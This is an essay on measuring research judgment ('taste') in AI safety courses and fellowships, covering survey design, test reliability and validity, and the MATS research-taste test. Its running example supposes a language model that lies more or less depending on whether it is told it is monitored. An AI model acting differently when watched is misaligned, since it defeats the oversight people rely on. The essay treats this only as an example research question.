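# Measuring research judgment in AI safety courses

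## What research judgment is and what a test of it must show

Research judgment is skill at deciding which questions, methods and results deserve effort or belief, before anyone knows the outcome. People in AI safety, the field that works on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, often call it "research taste". Some of the courses that bring newcomers into the field promise to develop it, but their evaluations mostly record participants' confidence, worry about AI and career plans. All of these can change a lot without participants getting any better at judging research.

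Suppose two participants, Mira and Tom, take the same course. Mira begins with a 5% estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe and leaves at 30%, mostly because her teachers impress her and seem convinced. Tom begins at 10%. Halfway through, he notices that one argument on the reading list rests on an experiment with no proper comparison group, so he gives it little weight, and he leaves at 10%. A before-and-after survey of risk estimates would record a 25-point rise for Mira and no change for Tom, so it could not distinguish him from someone who never did the reading. If the organisers count rising concern as learning, they will conclude that Mira learned and Tom did not.

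Mira may have been reasonable to change her mind, since the opinions of people who have studied a subject are evidence and a newcomer has some reason to rely on them. But the survey measures only how her beliefs changed, not whether her new belief has better support or whether she could tell a good argument from a bad one. Tom has shown at least once that he can tell them apart, but the survey doesn't record this.

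### The courses and what they promise

Introductory courses are mostly reading and discussion. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* takes 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. For each unit, participants read and write for two or three hours, then spend two hours on a video call with about eight others and an expert facilitator. The syllabus covers the main technical approaches, including interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and AI control (getting safe work out of a model that may not be trustworthy). BlueDot says it has trained more than 10,000 people across its courses since 2022.

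Bootcamps teach people to build things. In the eighth run of ARENA, a five-week programme in London in May and June 2026, 26 participants did exercises in neural networks, interpretability, reinforcement learning and the evaluation of language models, then spent the last week on projects.

Mentored fellowships are closer to an apprenticeship. MATS, a nonprofit that pairs new researchers with experienced ones, will run its next fellowship for 12 weeks from January 2027 in Berkeley and London, with mentors from AI companies and independent research groups. According to *Applying to MATS*, a guide for prospective fellows, most fellows scope an independent project with their mentor in the early weeks, then keep revising a research plan as they work. Some continue for another six to twelve months.

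These programmes don't all promise the same thing, so it would be unfair to hold them to the same test. Judgment is not among ARENA's four stated aims, which are recruiting good people, teaching machine-learning skills, connecting participants to the field and speeding up their careers. BlueDot Impact advertises that its course builds "strategic clarity about which safety problems matter most", which is effectively a claim about research judgment. MATS goes furthest, having set out to select and develop fellows for depth in a specialism, breadth across the field, and taste.

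### The parts of research judgment

MATS has used "taste" to mean good judgment about the direction and strategy of research. This includes deciding which questions and sub-questions to investigate, which hypotheses to consider, which assumptions to test, how to measure progress, how to present findings, how to weigh risks such as making AI more capable, and when to drop a line of research or change course. In late 2025, MATS held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, which produced a shorter definition. In it, taste means recognizing promising directions, cutting a project to a workable size and setting sensible priorities, all without constant supervision. MATS calls it perhaps the most essential and elusive skill to cultivate.

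Nobody can test all of that at once, but an evaluator could set tasks for four parts of it. An example helps to distinguish them. Suppose a fellow wants to know whether a language model lies less when its instructions mention that someone is monitoring it.

*Choosing a question* comes first. It means judging whether a question is worth three months of a fellow's time, compared with the other things they could do. An evaluator can test this by giving people several proposals and asking which ones they would back.

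*Predicting a result* means committing to a number before running the experiment, such as a 70% chance that the rate of lying falls by at least half. Anyone can check afterward whether it fell that much.

*Spotting a flaw* might mean noticing that the instructions that mention monitoring are also twice as long and contain many rules about honesty. Those rules alone could cause a drop in lying, so the experiment would not show whether monitoring had any effect.

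*Knowing when to stop* matters two weeks in, when the effect disappears as soon as the fellow rewords the instructions. The fellow then has to decide whether to investigate further or drop the project.

MATS also includes skills outside these four parts, such as presenting findings well. Leaving them out is a real omission, but writing is easier to examine in other ways, and the four parts are where a researcher has to decide before knowing the answer.

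A score on any such task will also reflect things other than judgment. Knowledge is the hardest to exclude because judgment requires some of it. For example, a person who doesn't know how sensitive models are to wording will not see the problem with the longer instructions. But someone can know every technique on a syllabus and still choose a pointless research question. A partial remedy is to give all test-takers the same background sheet and a separate knowledge quiz, then check whether the judgment score adds any information beyond the quiz score.

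Technical execution, the ability to make the experiment run, is another distinct skill, and a finished project reflects both it and the researcher's judgment, along with the mentor's judgment. Organisations told MATS that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who execute well only under close supervision. The same interviewees expected demand for junior technical execution to fall within two to five years as AI takes over more of it, while roles that depend on taste and strategic judgment become more important. These are impressions from interviews rather than measurements of the job market, but if they are roughly right, a test that mainly rewards coding speed will become less useful.

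In Mira's case, agreement with the field is mistaken for research judgment. A participant can learn which topics senior people like and repeat them back, and on many tests this will look exactly like good judgment.

People's confidence in their own judgment is easy to ask about, but Kahneman and Klein concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that it doesn't reliably track their skill. Intuitions that come from real skill feel the same as intuitions that come from a crude mental shortcut.

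### Why the skill is slow to learn and hard to test

The two psychologists came to that conclusion from opposing starting points. Klein had studied commanders of firefighting companies, who made good decisions under pressure, usually without comparing options. Kahneman, as a young man, had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he knew how each would turn out, then learned from the training school that his unit's assessments predicted almost nothing. Klein and Kahneman wanted to know how the two situations differed.

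Their answer has two conditions. First, the environment must be regular, meaning that there are stable links between the cues a person can pick up and what happens next. Second, the person must have the opportunity to learn those links through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Firefighting largely qualifies, because there are signs before a burning building collapses. Picking individual stocks does not, because any public sign of a rise would already be reflected in the price. A regular environment can still involve chance. Poker counts as regular because skilled players reliably find the better bets, even though they still lose plenty of hands.

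(Kahneman and Klein call such environments "high-validity". The validity of a test, which comes up below, is a separate idea.)

Some parts of AI safety research meet these conditions, and small experiments meet them best. A researcher can often predict the result of one in the morning and have it by the evening, and the same mistakes, such as a missing comparison or a leaky dataset, recur. Someone who makes and checks a few hundred such predictions has a decent chance of improving.

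Feedback on the choice of research questions is much worse. It takes months or years to arrive and is hard to interpret, since a project may have failed because of a bad question, bad code or bad luck. Researchers get no feedback at all on the questions they turned down. Models also change quickly, so a rule of thumb from one generation may not hold for the next. And much of the work ultimately aims to prevent harm from systems that don't exist yet, so the most important feedback could arrive too late for anyone to learn from it. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar position among finance professionals and intelligence analysts, who get ample feedback on short-term tasks but delayed, sparse and ambiguous feedback on long-term ones. Success on the short-term tasks makes them overconfident in their long-term judgments.

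Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein borrow an example of what the psychologist Robin Hogarth called a "wicked" environment. An early twentieth-century physician had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid, and he checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients. His hunches kept coming true because he was spreading the disease. A milder version can occur in research when a prominent researcher backs a topic. Students and money follow, papers appear, and the topic looks like a good choice in hindsight, partly because of the backing.

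A person may therefore be good at some of the four parts of judgment and worse at others. Kahneman and Klein think that such "fractionated expertise" is the rule in the professions. Auditors, for instance, can be expert with hard data like accounts receivable but do much less well with signs of fraud. A high score for finding flaws therefore doesn't show that someone chooses questions well, and an evaluator who wants to claim that needs to test it too. The senior researchers who grade these tests may be just as uneven, since they too learned to choose questions through slow and unclear feedback.

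### Reliability, validity and the criterion

Reliability is how far a measure gives the same answer when someone repeats it or when another rater does the scoring. An evaluator can look for it across the items of a test, across raters or across repeat sittings, as Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, sets out. It usually runs from 0, pure noise, to 1, no noise. Adding comparable raters raises it in a predictable way. If one rater's scores have reliability ρ, the total from k raters has

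kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

so a single grader at 0.5 becomes 0.67 with two graders and 0.8 with four.

Validity is how well the evidence supports treating a score as a measure of what it is supposed to measure. A reliable score can still be invalid. For example, the word count of a research plan is almost perfectly reliable, since any two people will get the same number, but it is a very poor measure of judgment. A test can also be less valid because it leaves out important parts of the skill or measures something else, such as fluency in English. Validity always depends on what the score is used for, so a score that is good enough for deciding who needs extra help during a course might be unfit for deciding who should lead a project.

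Evaluators check a test by comparing its scores with a criterion, an outcome such as mentor ratings or publications. The criterion is usually also a measurable proxy for research judgment, so a test that predicts mentor ratings well may measure research judgment, or it may measure mentors' preferences instead.

Rank correlation is one of two numbers often used to describe how well a test matches a criterion. It compares two orderings of the same people and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical). If a test ranks five fellows 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and their mentors rank them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the rank correlation is 0.8.

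The AUC ("area under the curve") suits criteria with only two values, such as getting an offer or not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success scored higher on the test than a randomly chosen non-success. Three successes and four non-successes make twelve pairs, and if the success has the higher score in nine of them, the AUC is 9/12, or 0.75. Random scores would give about 0.5. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.634, which means that an applicant whom mentors ranked outscored one whom they didn't rank in about 63 pairs out of 100.

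### How noise and selection shrink a correlation

Even a good test will look mediocre against a noisy criterion. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much, and Ellis gives the formula, which in plain words is:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of test × reliability of criterion)

Here r is the ordinary correlation coefficient, which is calculated from scores instead of ranks but has the same scale. Suppose the true correlation between judgment on a test and judgment on the job is 0.6, which would be very good, and the test and the mentor ratings each have a reliability of 0.5. The square root of 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.5, so the evaluator sees 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and may well conclude that the test is weak. With four comparable graders for each measure, the evaluator would see 0.48 for the same test.

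This happens with real data as well as in theory. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* (2024) cut down the data from pairs of psychological tasks to reach various levels of reliability, repeating the draw 1,000 times. When reliability was low, the observed correlation tended to fall below the true one.

The formula can be run backwards to correct a low correlation, but Ellis treats accurate knowledge of the reliability as the essential condition for doing so. Dividing 0.3 by 0.5 recovers the 0.6 only because the example supplied the reliabilities. Without that knowledge, someone could divide a chance correlation of 0.1 by a guess of 0.2 and get 0.5. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the same mentor marks the test and later rates the fellow, one misjudgment can affect both numbers and raise the correlation.

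Selection also weakens the correlation between a test and later success, because courses can usually follow only the people they admitted, and those people resemble each other on whatever got them in. This effect is called range restriction. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, show its size with artificial data, for which they know the true correlation. An imaginary medical school admits the best 20% of 1,000 applicants based on the sum of an entrance test and school grades. The test correlates 0.57 with later success across all applicants, but only 0.37 among those admitted.

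A small part of that drop occurs because applicants with poor grades get in only if their test score is excellent. Among those admitted, grades and test scores are therefore negatively correlated, and each partly hides the other's predictive value. Removing this effect raises the figure from 0.37 to 0.40. Range restriction accounts for the rest of the gap. Most of the statistical corrections that Zimmermann and colleagues tried came close to the true value on average, but they also need the rejected applicants' test scores, so a programme has to keep those.

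AI safety programmes are much more selective than the imaginary medical school. ARENA's 26 finishers came from 571 applications, fewer than one in twenty. A group that small also makes estimates imprecise. With 26 people, an observed correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.6, which is consistent with both a useless test and an excellent one.

### Who decides what the right answer is

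Every test of judgment needs an answer key, and there are two main ways to get one. Consensus scoring marks an answer by how well it agrees with experts. Outcome scoring marks it by what later turned out to be true.

The choice goes back to how one recognises an expert. Researchers in Klein's tradition mostly rely on peers. A fire captain counts as an expert if colleagues say that a fire would not have spread so far under that captain. Researchers in Kahneman's tradition prefer to check accuracy, and they set a higher standard by comparing professionals with a statistical model that makes the best use of the same information. An experienced clinician can be more accurate than every novice and still be less accurate than the model. Kahneman and Klein accept the peer method only if the peers agree and there is evidence that their agreement reflects real success. Consensus scoring in AI safety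 has difficulty meeting both conditions, since experienced researchers often disagree about which proposals are worth doing, and there is little evidence on whether the proposals they do agree on turn out better.

Outcome scoring avoids the circularity, but evaluators have to wait for outcomes, and any single outcome depends heavily on luck. A sound prediction can turn out wrong, so an evaluator needs many predictions from each person before the luck averages out. That is practical for experiments that take a day, but not for research agendas that take five years.

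Tom would lose marks under consensus scoring if most experts accept the argument he rejected. Under outcome scoring, he would get full credit if someone later reran the experiment with a proper comparison group and the effect vanished, but only after the course had ended. Outcomes are the natural standard for scoring predictions, and for flaws an evaluator can plant the error and so know the answer in advance. For the choice of a research question, expert opinion is usually the only standard available. Decisions about when to stop may be the hardest to score, because no one learns what another month of work on an abandoned project would have found.

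## Surveys of confidence, risk estimates and career plans

AI safety courses usually check their effect by asking participants the same questions before and after. In the eighth run of ARENA, for example, the 26 people who finished rated themselves from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert) before the first day and again on the last. The organisers published the average for each question.

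| Average rating out of 10 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability overall | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| Identifying circuits | 4.3 | 7.9 |
| Building a one-layer transformer | 6.6 | 9.2 |
| Reinforcement learning overall | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Building a DQN agent | 3.3 | 7.9 |
| Building a PPO agent | 2.9 | 7.6 |
| Evaluations overall | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Designing an evaluation | 5.0 | 8.1 |
| Confidence that AI safety is the right field | 7.4 | 8.7 |

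(A circuit is a group of components inside a model that together do some job. Transformers are the networks behind today's language models, and DQN and PPO are two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. ARENA's summary gives 6.4 for the final interpretability rating, and the body of its report gives 6.3.)

Gains of around three points are unlikely to be noise, since participants had spent five weeks on the exercises. But nearly all of these questions are about technique, and someone could build a PPO agent in an afternoon without knowing whether the experiment they want it for is worth running.

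Designing an evaluation comes closest to judgment, since it depends on noticing what else could produce a high or low score, but its ratings are also the hardest to take at face value. Of the three technical domains, evaluations had the largest rise in confidence and the highest final rating. Yet in their written comments, some participants wanted more explicit guidance on what distinguishes a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. They also felt that the exercises gave them less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. ARENA doesn't link comments to ratings, so the confident participants and the ones who asked for guidance may be different people. A simpler explanation is that a badly designed evaluation still produces a score, so participants may not notice their mistakes as easily as they would with a reinforcement-learning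 agent, which usually fails to learn if it has a bug.

ARENA also asked participants for the most valuable thing they had gained, and sorted the answers into 39 mentions: 18 of skills and knowledge, 12 of personal connections, 5 of confidence and 4 of career prospects. Elsewhere in the comments, one participant described something closer to judgment, "orienting myself to what people seem to think is important". That is a sensible thing for a newcomer to learn, and roughly what Mira learned.

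### When the scale moves

A before-and-after comparison assumes that a rating of 4 means the same thing both times, but training can change what it means. Suppose a physicist rates her interpretability skills at 4 before the course because she has read and understood a few papers. Five weeks later, she has seen what good interpretability researchers can do. She now rates herself at 5 and thinks she started at 2. The survey records a gain of one point, but she would put it at three. Psychologists call this a response shift. It can also go the other way, as when a software engineer rates himself at 2 because the subject sounds forbidding, then finds that he already knew half of it.

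Some of ARENA's numbers look like a response shift. Participants' rating of their reinforcement learning overall rose by 3.0 points, but their confidence in building the two kinds of agent rose by 4.6 and 4.7. "Reinforcement learning" may have come to seem like a bigger subject as they learned more of it, while "build a DQN agent" stayed the same task. Or they may have felt sure of the specific things they had built the week before. The other domains don't show which explanation is right, because confidence in identifying circuits rose more than interpretability overall, but confidence in designing an evaluation rose less than evaluations overall.

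ARENA tried to deal with the problem in its seventh run, in January and February 2026, by asking participants in the final survey "in hindsight, how accurately do you think you assessed your own knowledge" five weeks earlier. The organisers had in mind the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate it. The 29 participants split about equally between having overestimated themselves, underestimated themselves and got it right. In the eighth run, most thought they had been broadly accurate, a significant minority thought they had underestimated themselves, and only two thought they had overestimated themselves. If they are right, the raw gains for the eighth cohort are slightly too large, because more people underrated their starting knowledge than overrated it.

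That is useful to know, but the question as ARENA reports it shows only the direction of the error, not its size. The physicist could report that she had overrated herself, but nobody could work out from this that she had gained three points instead of one. A better question would ask participants to rate where they were five weeks ago, using the scale as they understand it today. Both ratings would then be on the same scale, and subtracting the earlier one from the final one would give the gain. But this method relies on memory, and after five weeks of hard work people have some reason to remember starting from a low point.

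No version of the question can correct the final rating. If a participant leaves believing she is a 7 at evaluations, when a competent examiner would give her a 4, her final rating will be too high even if she answers the hindsight question sincerely.

Comparisons between groups are even less reliable. Participants in the seventh run began with higher self-ratings than those in the eighth, 4.0 against 3.0 in reinforcement learning and 4.5 against 3.7 in evaluations. The seventh run's ratings were also higher than those of earlier runs, which ARENA took as consistent with its impression of a particularly high-powered cohort. But ARENA did not conclude from the eighth run's lower ratings that its cohort was weaker. Applications had risen by about half since the seventh run, and twelve of the participants had or were working towards doctorates. The organisers thought that doctoral researchers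 from other fields were probably more conscious of what they didn't know. Both readings are plausible, but if ratings can reflect modesty as well as skill, an organiser can't use them to judge which cohort was better.

MATS has explicitly asked scholars in its research programme about their research taste. The winter 2023–24 programme had 63 scholars, and the average scholar rated their improvement in research taste at +1.35 on a ten-point scale. Scholars reported larger gains in breadth of knowledge (+1.93) and technical depth (+1.53), and a slightly smaller gain (+1.25) in constructing a theory of change, an account of how a piece of research would reduce risk.

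This is at least about the right skill, but people need taste to rate their own. A scholar who can't see that their questions are weak won't see it when filling in the form either. A scholar whose taste has improved a great deal may now see the flaws in last year's project and give a low rating. A gain of 1.35 is compatible with either case. MATS also had mentors rate their scholars, which avoids this problem but introduces others.

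### Career plans

Participants in ARENA's eighth run became 1.3 points more confident that AI safety was the right field for them. In the seventh run, confidence rose 0.4 points, from 8.3 to 8.7. Both cohorts finished at the same level, so the gains differ only because the eighth cohort started lower. ARENA suggests the larger gain shows that the programme helps people test their fit. It says a loss of confidence would be an equally useful outcome.

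Someone who discovers in five weeks that research bores her has saved herself several years, so a fall in interest can be a good result. If a rise and a fall are both good results, the average change in interest can't be used to score the course.

By the end of the eighth run, six participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, all secured before the programme began. Six were in hiring processes, two of them as a direct result of attending. Eight were applying for jobs, five planned to, and one was heading for work that combines AI safety and biosecurity. These are mostly intentions, stated on the last day of a programme that participants had enjoyed a great deal (8.8 out of 10). Establishing what they go on to do takes follow-up.

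For judgment, the reasons behind a plan matter more than how firm it is. Eighteen of the 26 reported that their career goals had shifted at least partly during the programme. One person might move from a crowded topic to a neglected one after working out that the crowded one had little left to find, while another might move the opposite way after enjoying lunch with someone who works on the crowded topic. Both would report that their goals had shifted, so their answers wouldn't show this difference in reasons.

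### Risk estimates

Mira is fictional, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured changes much like hers around a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13. The study's two authors were therefore the two people on stage. The survey was anonymous and the paper gives the full wording of the questions, so there is no particular reason to distrust the numbers, but the authors' interpretation of them needs more care.

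About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. Respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded, by choosing one of seven ranges. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Kestin and Soares use the midpoints of these ranges to report a rise from 50% to 70%.

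Much of the median's twenty-point rise after an hour's discussion comes from the width of the ranges, because a median that crosses from one range to the next moves by a whole range. The mean rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one the second time and 6 chose a lower one.

Who moved depended heavily on how much they had already heard about the subject.

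| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing at all. The rank correlation between familiarity and the change in estimate was −0.38. Familiarity was not significantly related to estimates before the event, but afterwards people with more familiarity gave lower estimates, with a correlation of −0.25.

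At least two explanations would produce this table. The newcomers may have heard good arguments for the first time and changed their views as they should, while the well-read had taken those arguments into account years ago. Or the newcomers may have been easier to persuade of anything, because they didn't know what a critic would say.

Kestin and Soares also use people's confidence to support the first explanation. Average confidence in the risk estimate rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people whose estimates went up tended to become more confident too (a rank correlation of 0.29). Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs, with a sense of greater clarity. But persuasion also makes people more confident, even when the argument is bad. Confidence rose most, by 0.80, among people with only a little prior familiarity. They had just spent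 an hour on a question specialists disagree about, with counterarguments included, and a careful newcomer might reasonably have become less certain.

The experts' answers are weak evidence that the people who knew most saw through the talk, because only two of the ten changed their estimates and the experts were self-described. Kestin and Soares tentatively suggest that experts were better placed to engage with some of the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human data. They may be right, but a person's estimate can fall because they noticed a flaw in an argument, because the speaker annoyed them, or because they were wavering between two neighbouring ranges and picked the lower one the second time.

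It is just as hard to tell why the 54 respondents who didn't change their answers kept them the same. Some may have weighed every argument, as Tom would, and found nothing new, while others may not have been paying attention.

Scoring the estimates would require a reference answer. When a 2023 survey put a similar question to AI researchers, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The Harvard newcomers moved further from those experts but closer to Soares, so the choice of reference answer would determine who had improved. Kestin and Soares caution against comparing the surveys directly, since the populations and wording differ and AI advanced a great deal in the two and a half years between them. The estimates can't be scored by the outcome either, because there is only one future to check them against, and if the answer turns out to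 be yes, there may be no one left to check.

Belief change could give some information about judgment if an organiser wrote two versions of a talk and randomly assigned people to them. One version would use the best available arguments, and the other would use arguments that sound just as good but contain known errors. An audience with good judgment should change its views more after the sound version. If both versions shift people by twelve points, the shift reflects the speaker's fluency. The Harvard survey had no such contrast, and neither does an ordinary course survey in which everyone does the same reading and answers the same question twice.

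### Courses that aim at independent thinking

A course that sets out to develop independent thinking has more reason than ARENA to measure it. AI Safety Collab's *The Alignment Mapping Program* (2025) describes an eight-week pilot of such a course. Participants first mapped the problems that misaligned AI could cause, working from first principles, and then mapped possible solutions and their own route into the field. After that, they studied established researchers such as Paul Christiano and Chris Olah and compared each one's picture with their own. They spent the last week planning. This order makes sense because people who have already written down their own view can see exactly where an expert disagrees with it.

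About 25 people took part in 2024, in four online groups and one in Gothenburg. The organisers' evidence of success is positive comments about the mapping weeks and a survey with five respondents, three of whom thought the programme should be a core part of every AI safety researcher's path. Even if those five were typical, the true figure could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They may well not have been typical, since about 30% of participants had dropped out after the third week. The question is also odd for this purpose, because a programme could be popular with people who finish it holding exactly the same views as its organisers.

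In the feedback, one participant objected to building on the first set of problems and solutions for the rest of the course, arguing that newcomers' beliefs are raw and likely to change. This complaint is more relevant to judgment than the survey result is, because it makes a reasonable point about when to abandon a plan. The organisers treated it as a comment on the timetable, which was also reasonable.

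The pilot must also have produced better material than its survey. Each participant drew a map before reading the experts and could have redrawn it afterwards. A grader who didn't know which map came first could have checked whether the later one had fewer gaps, and whether the changes went beyond copying the experts' headings. *The Alignment Mapping Program* reports no scoring of the maps, though it does report sensible changes to the course, such as covering fewer researchers and giving clearer instructions.

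BlueDot's *Context Week* brought 24 people to Berkeley from 31 August to 3 September 2026, some exploring AI safety and others already working in it. They read primary sources on AI's capabilities and risks, debated assigned positions, compared strategies for responding to advanced AI, and wrote career memos setting out their options and open questions. Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman's article for BlueDot, *Can you teach context?* (2026), describes the week as an experiment in helping people understand AI safety and decide how to contribute. BlueDot's programme page lists the activities but gives no results.

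The title is a good question, and answering it would take more than asking participants whether they now have context. Here too, evaluators could use work from the activities. Participants who argue an assigned position well show that they understand it, whether or not they hold it, which a survey of beliefs can't show. Evaluators could also compare a career memo written on the first day with a rewrite from the fourth to see whether the participant's reasons had improved or only their enthusiasm had grown. Both methods would need graders with a standard for judging the work.

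### Self-ratings against scored work

Whether self-ratings are good enough depends on how closely they follow performance. Deslauriers and colleagues tested this with introductory physics students at Harvard in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom* (2019). They randomly assigned students to either a polished lecture or a class in which they struggled with the problems themselves before hearing the solution, then swapped the groups for a second topic. Students learned more in the active classes, as measured by a test, but felt that they had learned less. People mistake the ease of following a smooth explanation for learning.

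A change to how an AI safety course is taught could therefore raise participants' self-ratings while they learn less. Self-ratings could also be too low. ARENA's participants spend most of their time on exercises, often in pairs, so they could be underrating what they learned.

In *Faculty mentors’, graduate students’, and performance-based assessments of students’ research skill development*, Feldon, Maher and colleagues (2014) compared three assessments of the research skills of graduate students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics: the student's own, the faculty mentor's, and independent ratings of research proposals the student had written. In most cases, students and mentors mentioned different strengths and weaknesses. When both mentioned the same characteristic, they disagreed about the student's ability in 44% of cases in the autumn and 75% in the spring. In most categories,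 neither the students' views nor the mentors' matched the proposal scores more often than expected by chance.

The result reflects as poorly on mentors as on students. Pairs disagreed more by the spring, even though they had worked together for longer. But the percentages cover only the characteristics that both people mentioned, which may have differed between the two semesters, so the increase doesn't prove that anyone's perception got worse.

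The proposal scores are also imperfect measures of a student's skill. If the scoring was noisy, even accurate self-ratings would match the scores poorly, as Spearman's formula shows. Much of the same team used a careful scoring process in a companion study, Timmerman, Feldon and colleagues' *Performance-based assessment of graduate student research skills* (2013). They collected proposals from 100 graduate students in the autumn and again in the spring. Raters who didn't know who had written a proposal scored it from 0 to 3 on each of ten criteria. The raters practised together for four rounds before starting, at least two of them scored each proposal, and they discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus.

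The results were less consistent than self-ratings usually are. Students with at most two semesters of research experience improved significantly on four of the ten criteria: explaining why the research matters, framing testable hypotheses, using the literature and planning the data analysis. More experienced students improved significantly on two, data analysis and drawing conclusions from data. With twenty comparisons, about one significant result would be expected by chance, and the gain in drawing conclusions (p = 0.047) is the most likely to be that one.

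Neither group improved significantly on controls and reliability, on experimental design, or on considering alternative explanations and limitations. These three criteria are the closest to spotting a flaw, the part of research judgment that Tom showed. A year of graduate school is much longer than any of the courses described here. The rubric has only four levels and could easily miss a small gain, so the result doesn't show that these skills can't be taught. But a single rating by the same students of their "research skills" would probably have shown a general improvement and hidden the difference between the criteria.

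None of these students was taking an AI safety course. An ARENA participant who has just built a transformer has better grounds for confidence than a student guessing at how good a proposal is, probably because the participant has had feedback. Self-ratings should be most accurate for tasks where people have recently seen themselves succeed or fail, and least accurate for choosing research questions, where almost nobody has had such feedback.

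### What surveys are good for

The first argument for surveys is that they are easy to run. A survey takes participants a few minutes and needs no graders, whereas Timmerman and colleagues needed at least two trained people for every proposal. Without a survey, a volunteer-run pilot with 25 participants may have no evaluation at all.

Surveys are also good at finding faults in a course. About ten of ARENA's 26 participants raised problems with the morning lectures, most often that they went too fast. Participants estimated that learning the week's material on their own would have taken 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning but only 1.3 weeks for evaluations. Even if both guesses are far off, the gap suggests where the teaching adds least, which a test score would not have shown.

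Surveys can also measure motivation, for which a participant's own report is the obvious source. Motivation matters because the field can't use the judgment of people who never enter it. Someone with excellent research taste who thinks she isn't technical enough will not apply for a fellowship, and a course that changes her mind is valuable even if it doesn't improve her taste. ARENA selects applicants partly for how likely they are to pursue AI safety over general AI development, so it has good reason to ask how sure they are about the field. A risk estimate may serve a similar purpose, since people who think a danger is serious are more likely to work on it.

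Motivation doesn't replace judgment, however. A researcher who becomes certain that AI safety is the right field but gets no better at choosing questions would count as a success on ARENA's form. That researcher may then spend two years, and a mentor's time, on a project that a more doubtful colleague would have dropped in a month.

Courses could learn more from their surveys with little extra work. They could ask about particular tasks instead of whole fields, and ask participants to re-rate their starting point as a number. Beside each risk estimate, they could ask which argument did most to change it and what evidence would change it back. In response, Mira would have to write that her teachers seemed convinced, while Tom could write about the missing comparison group. Someone would then have to read the answers and decide which was better. ARENA already gives applicants a coding test.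 Repeating a version of it on the last day would show how closely self-rated gains match measured ones, at least for programming.

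## The research-taste test given to MATS applicants in 2026

MATS gave applicants for its summer 2026 fellowship a test of research taste. Applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction, the "nanobot scenario", in a structured two-part exercise. Each applicant got a score for each part, a final score and a tier, from "exceeds expectations" down to "below expectations". The test avoids the main weakness of a self-rating because applicants have to use the skill instead of saying how much of it they have. It is probably the most direct attempt so far to measure research taste in newcomers.

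Applicants to the autumn 2026 cohort also took a research-taste test, which one successful applicant describes in *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026). The test took about an hour and a half and was set in a fictional scenario related to AI. Applicants mainly had to come up with hypotheses and decide which follow-ups to do first. The successful applicant thought it tested whether people could reason well without being overconfident or giving too much weight to irrelevant details.

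These tasks come close to testing the first part of research judgment, choosing a question, but on the small scale of choosing the next experiment. The fictional scenario also reduces the advantage of people who already know the literature. But nobody can run the fictional experiments, so if Tom ranks a follow-up last and the graders would have ranked it first, there is no way to find out who was right. The test can only reward agreement with the people who designed the scoring.

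### Where the figures come from

The results appear in *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a website with 31 short analyses of how MATS chooses its fellows. The site is unsigned and isn't on MATS's own domain, so it is not certain who published it. It was probably someone at MATS or working for it, because the analyses use mentors' ratings of earlier fellows and anonymised records of 2,203 applicants, which an outsider would not normally have. The site also gives the same cohort size as MATS's page for *Summer 2026*, 120 fellows and about 100 mentors, though anyone could have copied those figures.

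An AI system probably did some of the work. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, one of the 31 analyses, cites a file called CLAUDE.md, where users of Anthropic's coding tool keep their instructions to it. Some of the commentary also looks as if it was drafted before the results came in, since it explains what a high or low number would mean even though the actual number is already given beside it.

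The commentary doesn't always match the tables. MATS gave a separate writing test to 82 policy applicants. *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* states in its commentary that successful applicants scored visibly higher, but in the table, successful and unsuccessful applicants have the same mean (3.2) and median (3.5). Where the two conflict, the tables are safer to rely on because they are closer to the data.

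### Who took the test

About 2,200 people applied to the summer cohort. On the empirical track, which covers experimental research, language models graded each application, and MATS combined the grades into one score, weighted 50% for research skills, 35% for technical execution and 15% for soft skills. Applicants who got through then applied to streams, each made up of one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Each stream's mentors ranked the applicants they wanted, and MATS made about 120 offers.

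Streams could choose whether to use the taste test. Of the 791 empirical applicants at this stage, 393 took it. The analysts count an applicant as a success if at least one stream ranked them, which is easier than getting an offer. By that standard, 26% of those who took the test succeeded, compared with 11% of those who didn't.

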